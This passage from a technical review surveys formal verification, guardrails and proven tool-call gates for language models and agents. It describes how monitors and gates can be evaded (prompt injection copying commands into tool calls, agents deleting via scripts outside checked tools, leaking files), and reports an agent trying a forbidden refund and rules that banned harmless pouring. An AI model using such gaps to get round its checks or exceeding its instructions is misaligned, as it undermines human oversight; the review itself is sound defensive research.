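The competition's safeNLP benchmark is a careful attempt to get around this. It contains two classifiers, one for medical queries and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The second matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose what they are when asked. The designers built each input set in four steps:

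1. They took a sentence from the dataset, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. They generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant into 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box that contains all these points.

The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. α,β-CROWN decided every instance for these 4,000-parameter sentence classifiers, with a time limit of 20 seconds per instance. Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

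The proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting. If Sentence-BERT places a new phrasing outside the box, the proof does not apply to it. The box can also contain sentences with a different meaning, because a limited number of variants determines its position in 30 dimensions, where it has about a billion corners. If such a sentence falls inside, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

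On BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the box with a tighter shape that covers only mixtures of five paraphrases. This shape stretched up to 3,500 times as far as their usual boxes, but only between the paraphrases. In the first layer, they certified one head's top token in 43 to 57 percent of cases and the other's in 0 to 57 percent. Someone still had to choose the paraphrases, and all five needed the same number of tokens.

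### What statistical estimates guarantee

Sampling avoids the need for bounds. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) use it to estimate how often small changes of wording alter a model's answer. They tested two versions of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, their program generates up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with similar ones, runs the model on them all and fits a normal distribution to the model's confidence in its second-choice label. The two versions kept the correct label for 97.2 and 96.6 percent of variants.

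On six small networks, the method's estimates were within one percentage point of exact counts. But its statistical argument requires the confidence scores to follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation. They did for 82 percent of sentences in one version of the model and 75 percent in the other. The assumption failed for typing errors, although checking every possible single-letter error gave almost the same averages as the sample.

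Such an estimate measures how often a property holds, while a proof shows that it always holds. Levy and colleagues also applied the method to φ2 on five ACAS Xu networks and estimated that the property holds for 97 to 99 percent of inputs. Katz and colleagues had already found counterexamples to φ2 on 35 networks. Both results can be right, because one counterexample makes a property false even if the property holds for almost every input.

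The estimate also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the model fails, *P* the distribution used in testing and *Q* the distribution in use. If *Q* makes no input more than *c* times as likely as *P* does, then

*Q*(*F*) ≤ *c* × *P*(*F*).

The server agent's 3,000 clean test runs put an upper bound on *P*(*F*) of about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. If a new workload makes some tasks up to 20 times as common (*c* = 20), the failure rate could reach about 2 percent. An attacker can choose a text that has almost no chance of appearing in the tests, so *c* has no useful bound and the model could fail every time, however small *P*(*F*) is. More clean test runs would lower the bound on *P*(*F*) but wouldn't change *c*.

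Randomised smoothing gives some protection against an attacker by running a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. Its guarantee covers every sufficiently small change to the input, but it applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network, and holds only with high probability.

### Checking the likeliest outputs

Probabilistic model checking covers several steps of generation. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a tree of possible continuations from one prompt. At each step, the method keeps the most likely tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold *α* or it has kept *k* tokens. It puts all other tokens into a single end state. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the text in the tree has some property, such as containing more male than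 female words.

The test on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, used the prompt "The player won because", with *α* = 0.8, *k* = 15 and five new tokens. The tree had about 255,000 states. Building and checking it took over 13 hours and gave a probability of 3.65 percent for male-leaning text.

This number is a lower limit for the model itself, because the text outside the tree could be male-leaning too. Following 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps may leave only 0.8⁵ = 33 percent in the tree, and less if 15 tokens don't add up to 80 percent at some step. In another test, with *α* = 0.6 and ten new tokens, the tree might hold as little as 0.6 percent of the probability. The method can prove that a bad output is likely, but a result of zero does not prove that it is impossible, because the tree leaves out rare outputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

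### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers who understand the mechanism may be able to write a much shorter proof. Suppose a small transformer has to find the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64. Testing every input takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs. But if the model works by giving most of its attention to the largest number, and each attention score depends on only two numbers, a proof can start from the 64² = 4,096 possible scores.

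Researchers call this a compact proof. Zhang and colleagues describe *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) as the closest earlier work to their own, and note that it relies on handmade rules for one small transformer of this kind. Such a proof can cover every input, but it needs a task with a precise right answer and a mechanism simple enough for people to describe.

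In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried a similar approach on a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to choose whether a single or double quotation mark should close a quotation. Somani removed the layer normalisation, used a simpler form of attention and replaced the relevant attention head with a short program. The final circuit has only three connections. In 67 seconds, a solver proved that the circuit chose the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that no change of up to 0.01 in any value of its final internal vector would alter the choice.

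Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have established the first result, but the second requires a proof. Both results apply to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list.

### Is it worth verifying a small part?

A verified component could be useful even if the rest of the model is unverified. Ladner and colleagues report that safeNLP's designers suggested using a verified classifier to screen the inputs to a larger model. Existing tools can verify such a filter in seconds, and the proof stays valid when a developer retrains the larger model, as long as the filter and its encoder don't change.

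Verifying internal parts can also correct what researchers believe about them. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts, allowing each input value to change by 0.0005. They certified that one head kept its top token on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt.

Verifying one circuit may not be enough, because a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. When Somani installed programs in a tiny transformer and trained it further, the model recovered its performance by bypassing them. Proving the program correct would then have guaranteed little about the model's answers. Some behaviour also has no small circuit to verify. Choosing between square and curly closing brackets is almost the same task as choosing quotation marks, but the GPT-2-sized model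 needed all 144 attention heads to do it.

Filters are the better candidates for verification, because engineers can make every input pass through them. An attacker can still look for wording that the unverified encoder maps to the wrong place, and a filter that takes only the wording of a request as input can't check whether a server has a backup.

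## Can reachability analysis foresee where a language-model agent is heading?

Most guardrails for language models check one request at a time, so they can't show where a series of requests is leading. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts them with safety systems for robots, which predict several steps ahead and intervene even when the next action is harmless. Researchers have tried to give language models similar foresight by treating the generated text as a dynamical system, learning from simulated outcomes, or computing reachable sets from an explicit model of the road or software involved, but only the last approach has kept a guarantee.

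### Predicting offensive text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies backward reachability to a language model as it generates text. Its method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will enter its failure set.

The model's exact state includes stored results for every earlier token, so it keeps growing. BRT-Align replaces it with a single vector *z* of fixed length, the embedding of the latest token at the model's 20th layer. A classifier that recognises offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the failure set. If it gives the text so far a probability *c* of being offensive, the margin is

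*l* = 0.5 − *c*,

and the text counts as a failure once *c* reaches 0.5. The value of a state is the lowest margin the text will reach from there on:

*V*(*z*) = min over the remaining tokens of *l*.

This value function predicts what the model will do if nobody intervenes, so it has no maximum over policies, unlike the safety value function for the car.

Embeddings have far too many dimensions for a grid, so Karnik and Bansal train a small network to estimate *V* from each model's responses to a public set of prompts. This network estimates *V* at every token while the model writes. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the program tries random changes to the embedding, up to a fixed size, and applies the one with the highest estimated *V*.

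| Model | Offensive responses that steering made inoffensive | Best rival method | Inoffensive responses to all prompts, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 33% | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 48% | 90.1%, 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 38% | 92.5%, 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% | 96.1%, 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 98.1%, 98.3% |

The monitor typically raised its first correct alarm 7 to 12 tokens into a response. On Llama2-7b it flagged 98.5 percent of the responses that turned out offensive, but also 25 percent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 responses were offensive, it would catch about 98 of them and raise about 225 false alarms.

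The steering results probably look better than they are, because the classifier that defined failure during training also graded the output. Nonsensical text can pass if it avoids offensive words. One steered response from Llama2-7b included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The program can also make very large changes to the embedding, up to 100 units for Qwen2-1.5B, whose longest embedding measured only 80.

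With the exact value function, *V* ≤ 0 would prove that an offensive response is coming. BRT-Align can't prove this, partly because the network that estimates *V* has no error bound. The embedding also leaves out part of the state, so two texts with the same embedding may continue differently. Finally, the method assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, whereas deployed models usually sample. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) criticises safety tests that rely on greedy decoding or a few samples, because a model trained to refuse may still produce rare unsafe runs.

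Allowing for every possible token would not restore the guarantee. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives almost every token some probability, so the backward reachable tube, the set of texts that could become offensive, would contain nearly every text. A useful analysis of sampled text therefore has to estimate how likely a text is to become offensive.

The failure set is also wrong for agents. It covers offensive language, and an instruction to delete a server contains none at any token. Karnik and Bansal say the method would work with other classifiers, but a classifier that takes only the text as input has no access to the state of the server.

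### Learning from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes and train their guardrail, ReGuard, in simulators that report those outcomes. ReGuard is a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters. From a text description of the situation, it estimates a score *Q* for each possible action. *Q* is the smallest margin the system would have if the agent took that action and ReGuard chose all the later ones. If the agent's chosen action has a positive *Q*, it goes ahead. If not, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*. The same function therefore serves as both monitor and recovery policy, and training improves them together.

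In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step the controller reads a description of the scene and chooses left, straight or right. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent when it drove the whole way. A comparison policy that received the car's exact position and heading succeeded in 85.2 percent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5 percent.

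ReGuard's monitor is less reliable than its driving. Of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed, the monitor had flagged only 56 percent as unsafe. It allowed the other 44 percent because it overestimated the policy's ability to recover. The equivalent error in a Simplex architecture would be drawing the recoverable region too large, and the proof by induction would fail at the first action wrongly allowed.

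Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that can only stop the agent. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. They ended the simulation whenever the classifier raised an alarm, although a real car would have kept moving. This guardrail gave the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

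Adding a recovery policy to this monitor did little good. The policy had succeeded in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way, but the monitor switched to it too late. The car in the test travels at 10 m/s, has a turning radius of 12 metres, and covers 5 metres between decisions. Suppose a barrier extends 3 metres to either side of its path. If the car turned as sharply as possible from 9 metres away, it would move about 4.1 metres sideways by the time it reached the barrier and get past. But a monitor that checks only the next 5 metres finds no collision and lets the car drive straight on. At the next decision the barrier is 4 metres away, and the same turn moves the car only 0.7 metres sideways. The monitor now raises an alarm, but steering can no longer prevent the crash.

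The same problem arises with software agents. *PASTABench* (2026), a test for monitors of these agents, marks the turn in each run where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to prevent that harm.

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a software task, in which an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the model it was built from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without extra training, whereas training ReGuard for this task took 150 hours on one GPU.

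In another driving test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. With its advice, the share of successful drives rose from 45 to 64 percent, and from 26 to 42 percent when the driver heeded only urgent warnings. The comparison policy supplied the right manoeuvre in this test, so ReGuard did not have to work it out.

Pandya and colleagues state that ReGuard offers no formal guarantee and needs a simulator with reliable outcomes. For the cloud-server agent, this would mean a simulated account in which deleting the wrong server has realistic consequences. They also assume, in their mathematics, that what the agent has read identifies one state of the world. They note that a robust version would require every state consistent with the text to be safe. The server labelled "test" would then count as unsafe to delete, because its label might be out of date.

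### Safety rules given in words

ReGuard learns one fixed rule, so a company that changed its backup policy would have to retrain it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a more flexible filter for a robot arm. The filter takes its rule as text, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. As in ReGuard, a learned value function determines when to override the robot's usual controller.

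In 50 simulated scenes where the arm had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76 to 46 percent of runs, but successful placements also fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent. In a separate test, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26 percent of runs when the filter had trained with that object and in 52 percent when it had not.

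The simulator measured the distances that defined failure in these tests. Outside a simulator, something else would have to recognise failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether pictures showed the arm breaking its rule. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of the failures, and two models recognised none.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a more transparent method for robot navigation. A language model translates the instruction into a predefined template, and a separate filter enforces the resulting constraint. The translation can still be wrong, but a person can read the constraint before the robot moves. With a learned filter, the rule is only an input to a network, and people can find out how the network interprets it only by testing.

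### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Cars obey known equations, so engineers can use conventional reachability analysis even when a language model makes the decisions. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, place such an analysis between GPT-4o and a simulated car:

1. A program describes the lanes, the car's motion and the nearby vehicles in text.
2. GPT-4o returns three ranked manoeuvres, each of which combines a speed choice, such as slowing down, with a lane choice.
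3. The program translates each manoeuvre into temporal logic. It then computes which states the car could reach while following the manoeuvre and avoiding every place another vehicle is predicted to be.
4. The car carries out the first manoeuvre for which this set never becomes empty within the planning horizon. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, which the program computes in parallel.

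In one example, the car approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. This failed because the reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds: the car in front was predicted to occupy all the space the car could otherwise reach. The second choice, changing lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When the program also required the car to obey traffic rules, the third choice failed too, because the car was already too close to the one in front. The program then selected the fail-safe stop.

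An empty set proves that the car can't carry out the manoeuvre safely. A non-empty set is weaker evidence that it can, because the program over-approximates what the car can do, and the set may contain only states the car can't actually reach. A planner must still find an actual trajectory, and the long-term guarantee depends on the fail-safe plan.

Lin, Illing and Althoff compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in 90 simulated highway runs per method.

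| Method | Prediction of other vehicles | Runs without a collision | Time steps using the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | None | 67 of 90 | None available |
| SanDRA | Most likely path | 72 of 90 | 7% |
| SanDRA with traffic rules | Most likely path | 89 of 90 | 25–26% |
| SanDRA | All paths allowed by the model | 90 of 90 | 4–8% |
| SanDRA with traffic rules | All paths allowed by the model | 90 of 90 | 26–27% |

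Much of the difference comes from how the check predicts other cars' movements. If it considers only the most likely path, it can approve a manoeuvre that becomes fatal when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. Predicting every allowed path prevented all the collisions without greatly increasing fail-safe actions. Adding the traffic rules made the car drive more lawfully, but it braked far more often and covered less distance.

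The guarantee holds here because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o. The language model only ranks manoeuvres, while conventional software supplies the physics and the predictions. The checks took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took more than five seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres would also have been faster than asking the model.

The guarantee depends on accurate sensors and on other drivers staying within assumed limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 12 m/s². The simulated highway had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin, Illing and Althoff used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fail-safe. The 90 clean runs tested the design with this substitute.

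### Following data through a model

Engineers can trace the code around the model, even though software has no equations of motion. Program analysts have long studied whether data from one point in a program can reach another, such as whether a stranger's message can reach a command the computer will run.

In an agent, such a path often passes through a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant. An attacker could send a message containing a command, the model could copy the command into a tool call, and the assistant would run it and reveal the computer's password file. Ordinary analysis tools cannot follow the path through the model, because no source code describes what the model does with its input.

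A cautious analysis assumes that every input can affect every output. This misses nothing, but it raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous command from real programs, and an attacker's text could travel from one to the other in only 110 of them. Their method, PRISM, uses three language models to label how each input affected a sample output. It treats an input as blocked only if the model ignored it, refused it, or lacked the information or tools to use it. With GPT-5.5 tracing the rest of the path through the code, PRISM found 94 percent of the real paths, and 73 percent of its alarms were correct.

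Xu and colleagues call PRISM sound relative to its labels, which is much weaker than ordinary soundness. The labels come from runs with plausible inputs, and an attacker can write an input so that the model won't ignore it. PRISM is therefore useful for finding flaws but can't prove that none exist.

For the cloud-server agent, it is right to assume cautiously that any text the agent reads might influence any later tool call. If outsiders can write to a log file that the agent reads, data-flow analysis can't rule out their influence on any later deletion, so safety has to rest on conditions that no text can change.

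### Can the agent delete a server too early?

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose checking whether an agent could take a high-impact action before the required evidence exists. Their example is a shop's agent that must not issue a refund until the customer has returned the goods. The analysis over-approximates the states the agent might get into and checks for any path that reaches the refund before the return. A warning means only that the tools and rules permit such a path, and doesn't predict whether the agent will take it.

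The same analysis works for the cloud-server agent. Its safety specification depends on whether each server has a backup under 24 hours old and whether it has an employee's approval, so each server has four possible states. The analysis assumes that the agent may call any tool at any time, regardless of its prompt. If the deletion tool accepts every well-formed request, the agent can complete the forbidden path in one step by deleting the server immediately.

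Suppose the company now requires a fresh backup before the agent can ask for approval, and approval before it can delete. This looks safe, but the analysis must also allow for the passage of time, and it finds a longer path:

1. The agent backs up the server.
2. It asks an employee for approval.
3. The employee approves two days later, when the backup is too old.
4. The agent deletes the server.

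The deletion tool must therefore check both facts again at the moment of deletion. With that change, no forbidden path remains in the formal model. The result holds for every language model and every prompt because the analysis allowed every order of tool calls.

The number of states is manageable if the servers are independent. Two yes-or-no facts about each of 40 servers give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations, but the rule concerns one server at a time, so the analysis can check the four possible states of one server and reuse the result for the rest. This shortcut would not work if a tool could delete a disk shared by several servers.

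The proof also fails if the agent has a tool that the analysis left out. An agent with general command-line access could write a script that deletes the server without calling the deletion tool. Barke and Murali point out that agents can change their own plans, memory and code while they run, so the program that acts may differ from the one engineers checked. Over-approximation protects against unexpected choices by the model only among the actions and effects that engineers have listed.

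### Estimating the risk from logs

Some tools fail only occasionally. A backup, for example, might finish without an error and still be unusable. An analysis that checks only whether harm is possible would therefore rule out every deletion, so researchers have begun to estimate how likely harm is.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's run as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The state records what data the agent has accessed, which tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. All the agents tested eventually broke a safety rule when run without supervision. Even a small risk at each step can produce this result, since an agent with a 1 percent chance of a violation per step has a 63 percent chance of at least one within 100 steps. The more useful finding is that only some kinds of task have sharp points of no return.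 *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a similar chain while the agent is running and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

Such a chain mixes the agent's habits with the environment's responses, so its probabilities can change when a developer replaces the model. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two. They use logs only to estimate how the environment responds to each tool call, and assume that the agent always makes the worst permitted choice. The highest probability of harm within *k* steps is then

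*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted calls *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *V*₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Since the true probabilities *P* are unknown, the program uses the most dangerous ones that the logs can't rule out. It then removes permitted calls until the probability of harm is below a chosen limit.

The resulting bound applies to every agent that makes only permitted calls, so a company can replace the model without repeating the analysis. Baheri and Wei recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight models. The method also remained sound when the logs contained no example of a hazard, provided engineers had listed that hazard as a possible result.

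Setting a low upper limit on the failure rate takes a lot of data. Suppose an analysis covers 20 combinations of a state and a tool call, each with two possible results, at 95 percent confidence. If 1,000 logged backups all worked, the formula's upper limit on the failure rate is still 5.8 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3.3 million backups without a failure. The limit is so loose because it covers all 20 combinations at once and the formula does not take advantage of a record without failures.

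The guarantee also requires that the recorded facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects the next result. Baheri and Wei calculate how much a small violation weakens it. If earlier events can shift half a percentage point of probability at each step, the bound on harm rises by up to 25 percentage points over a 50-step task. The mislabelled invoice server shows how easily this can happen. Deleting it could do harm, depending on what people have stored there since someone last checked the label, and the recorded facts "labelled test" and "no recent traffic" don't include that information.

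## Can a proven gate limit an agent whose model is unproven?

Baheri and Wei's bound covers every agent that makes only permitted calls, so something has to block the other calls. A gate does this by checking each proposed action before the system executes it. It serves the same purpose as the decision module in a Simplex architecture, but checks tool calls instead of steering commands. For the cloud-server agent, the harness would send each tool call to the gate and run the call only if the gate allows it.

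### From a tool call to a verdict

A tool call is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, such as the name of a server to delete. The gate reads these, looks up any other facts its rules need, such as the age of the latest backup, and evaluates the rules. It should take those facts from records the agent can't edit.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides such rules into three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a call to the deletion tool. The check lists conditions that make the event risky, such as a backup more than 24 hours old. The enforcement stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or makes the language model reconsider. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so the server agent needs one rule for old backups and another for missing approvals.

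AgentSpec includes no proof about its rules. Their conditions are ordinary Python functions, and those for coding agents search the agent's code for risky commands. Wang and colleagues tested the rules with 25 kinds of risky instruction. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. The published figure is over 90 percent, which matches the count only if we exclude two categories. The agent's 58 programs in those categories didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. People reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

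Language models can write the rules too, but some of their rules are too narrow and others too broad. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from a tenth of the examples, and those rules flagged 87 percent of the risky code in the remaining examples. One rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Another, meant to prevent a household robot from causing dangerous spills, banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

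### A permission query, step by step

Even correct rules can go wrong when someone edits them. Suppose the company allows a deletion if an employee has approved it (*a*) and the latest backup is less than 24 hours old. With *b* for the backup's age in hours, the old policy is

Old = *a* and *b* < 24.

An engineer proposes a simpler version, in which the backup must carry today's or yesterday's date. If it is now *h* hours after midnight, a backup from yesterday can be up to 24 + *h* hours old, so the new policy is

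New = *a* and *b* ≤ 24 + *h*.

Does the new policy allow anything that the old one forbade? A constraint solver can answer this. It is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that there are none. Here it looks for a request that satisfies

New and not Old, with *b* ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *h* < 24.

1. New requires approval, so *a* must be true.
2. Since *a* is true, the old policy can forbid the request only if *b* ≥ 24.
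3. The remaining conditions are 24 ≤ *b* ≤ 24 + *h*.
4. *h* = 20 and *b* = 40 satisfy them.

At 8 p.m., the new policy would therefore accept a backup made at 4 a.m. the previous day. Tests run shortly after midnight would probably miss this, because at that hour the two policies differ only for backups about 24 hours old.

The engineer now adds *b* < 24 to the new policy. The third step becomes 24 ≤ *b* < 24, which no number satisfies. This proves that the corrected policy allows nothing the old one blocked, whatever the approval, the backup's age or the time of day. The opposite query, "Old and not New", shows whether the new policy blocks anything the old one allowed. If neither query has a solution, the two policies are equivalent.

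Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a tool that runs such queries on rules in CEL, a language for short logical expressions. In one example, a rule opens ports 80 and 443 only in production, and an agent rewrites it without brackets. Because "and" takes precedence over "or", the rewritten rule can open port 443 in any environment.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, includes a policy prover. The prover compares a policy, including any access that connected services add, with limits set by the operator. The proof covers only the permissions that NVIDIA has modelled. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also treats each action separately. A policy might let an agent both read a customer file and send messages to an outside website. Each permission may be within the limits, but an agent with both could leak the file.

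### Contracts, proofs and the order of calls

A gate that has to judge sequences needs a record of what has already happened. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, keep a list of trusted facts and give each tool a contract, written

{*P*} tool {*Q*}.

The tool runs only if the precondition *P* holds, and a new fact goes on the list only if the tool's result satisfies the postcondition *Q*. For the backup tool, *P* might require that the server exists, and *Q* might require the result to contain a valid backup number and time. For the deletion tool, *P* would require a fresh backup and an approval.

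ToolGate's design ensures that the list changes only through checked results, but Liu and colleagues derive the contracts from the tools' documentation and don't prove that they are right. Their tests measured reliability and included no attacks. Preconditions stopped 17.6 percent of calls, many of which contained invented values such as non-existent IDs. Postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8 percent, most often because the results were empty. With GPT-5.2, removing the postconditions lowered average task success by 10.8 percentage points, and removing the preconditions lowered it by 4.5. Preconditions matter more for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a server, because the gate checks postconditions only after the action.

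*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves properties of the code that implements the rules. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function and a set of formal conditions. After some tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every input. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. For the server agent, the function might take a backup's age and an approval flag, and the proof would establish that it returns "allow" only if the age is below 24 hours and the flag is true.

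The unproven steps come before and after the function. A language model writes the conditions, and if no user is available to settle an ambiguity, VeriGuard picks the most plausible reading. During operation, a language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. If the model misreads "I'll approve this tomorrow" as an approval, the proven function will allow a forbidden deletion.

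*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. One rule requires a shop's agent to identify a customer by email before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C translates the rule and the history of calls into a logical formula, and a constraint solver determines whether the next call would break the rule. Agent-C can do this while the model is still writing the call, and if the call is forbidden, it makes the model go back and write something else. This requires token probabilities that aren't available for commercial models, so with those models Agent-C asks for a whole new call.

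Kamath and colleagues report that every agent complied fully with the policies. This follows largely from the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that would break a rule. Instructions alone were not enough to ensure compliance, since in one test Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a different payment account even though its instructions forbade this.

Exact rules are also fast to evaluate. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that is built from a company's written policy and takes about 3 microseconds per decision. In 250 simulations, a language model doing the same job was called 347 times, and the difference in task success between the gate and the model was not statistically significant. A leading model wrote 15 rules for the gate at a cost of $1.02, but the gate rejected one when loading them and enforced the other 14. A company that did not notice would wrongly believe that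 all 15 rules were in force.

### Checking effects instead of commands

These gates work best when a call's name and arguments reveal what it will do. A command that runs a script called "cleanup" reveals very little, even if the script deletes a server. Tether, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2026, judges a command by its effects:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so the real files don't change. A proxy holds back any network requests.
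2. It records the program's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also labels data by sensitivity. Suppose an agent may upload a public status report but not the company's server inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report's file and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file has taken on the inventory's label. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate copies.

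System calls don't show what a program does with the data it reads, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as possibly containing data from the first. This over-approximation causes some false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the computer counts as reading the secret files, even if the agent never uses their contents.

The policy has 24 rules, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues prove seven properties of the policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machines and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helped to write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. The proofs cover every starting state and every sequence of allowed actions, however long. This is a considerable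 advance on earlier runtime monitors, whose guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of research up to May 2026 by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026).

But the proofs are about abstract actions, and Sistla and colleagues tested but did not prove correct the code that translates system calls into those actions. They generated random sequences of file operations, carried them out in many different ways and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent attack the system on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps it had found. The guarantee depends on the translation code, the operating system, the tracing program, the network proxy and Lean.

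Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. Even if these were a random sample of future attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The result may also overstate how well the policy works, because Sistla and colleagues refined it using runs from the same benchmarks. The scope excludes databases and programs that keep running in the background, which Tether can only block outright. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as a harmful change to code the agent is allowed to edit. In 28 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other, a monitor would have to understand the content.

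Sistla and colleagues ran the same tests on Auto Mode, a monitor for the coding agent Claude Code that relies on a language model. Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy as text, false alarms fell to 3.5 percent, below Tether's 4.7 percent, but it caught only 89.2 percent of the attacks. False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a gate with Tether's false alarm rate stops about 470 harmless runs for every attack.

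Tether would not be enough for the cloud-server agent. Tether's abstract actions include sending data to a host, but not deleting a server. Requests to list the servers and to delete one go to the same cloud provider, so the policy would treat them alike. The company would need another gate for the provider's interface. OpenShell has a component of this kind, which can let an agent read through an interface but not write.

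Some requests are dangerous only in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to fix a database connection and opens the database to the whole internet. The agent is authorised to change firewall settings and its request is valid. A rule against public databases would stop it, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand. He and Yu instead let several language models with different specialities vote on each change. This reduces errors without proving that any decision is safe.

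| Gate | Test | Effect on violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | Hazardous tasks completed fell to zero in all ten categories | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%; about 1 millisecond per check |
| ToolGate | Everyday tool use | Not tested against attacks | Task success with GPT-5.2 was 57.0%, compared with 37.6% without contracts |
| Agent-C | Customer service with GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | Tasks completed within policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6% |
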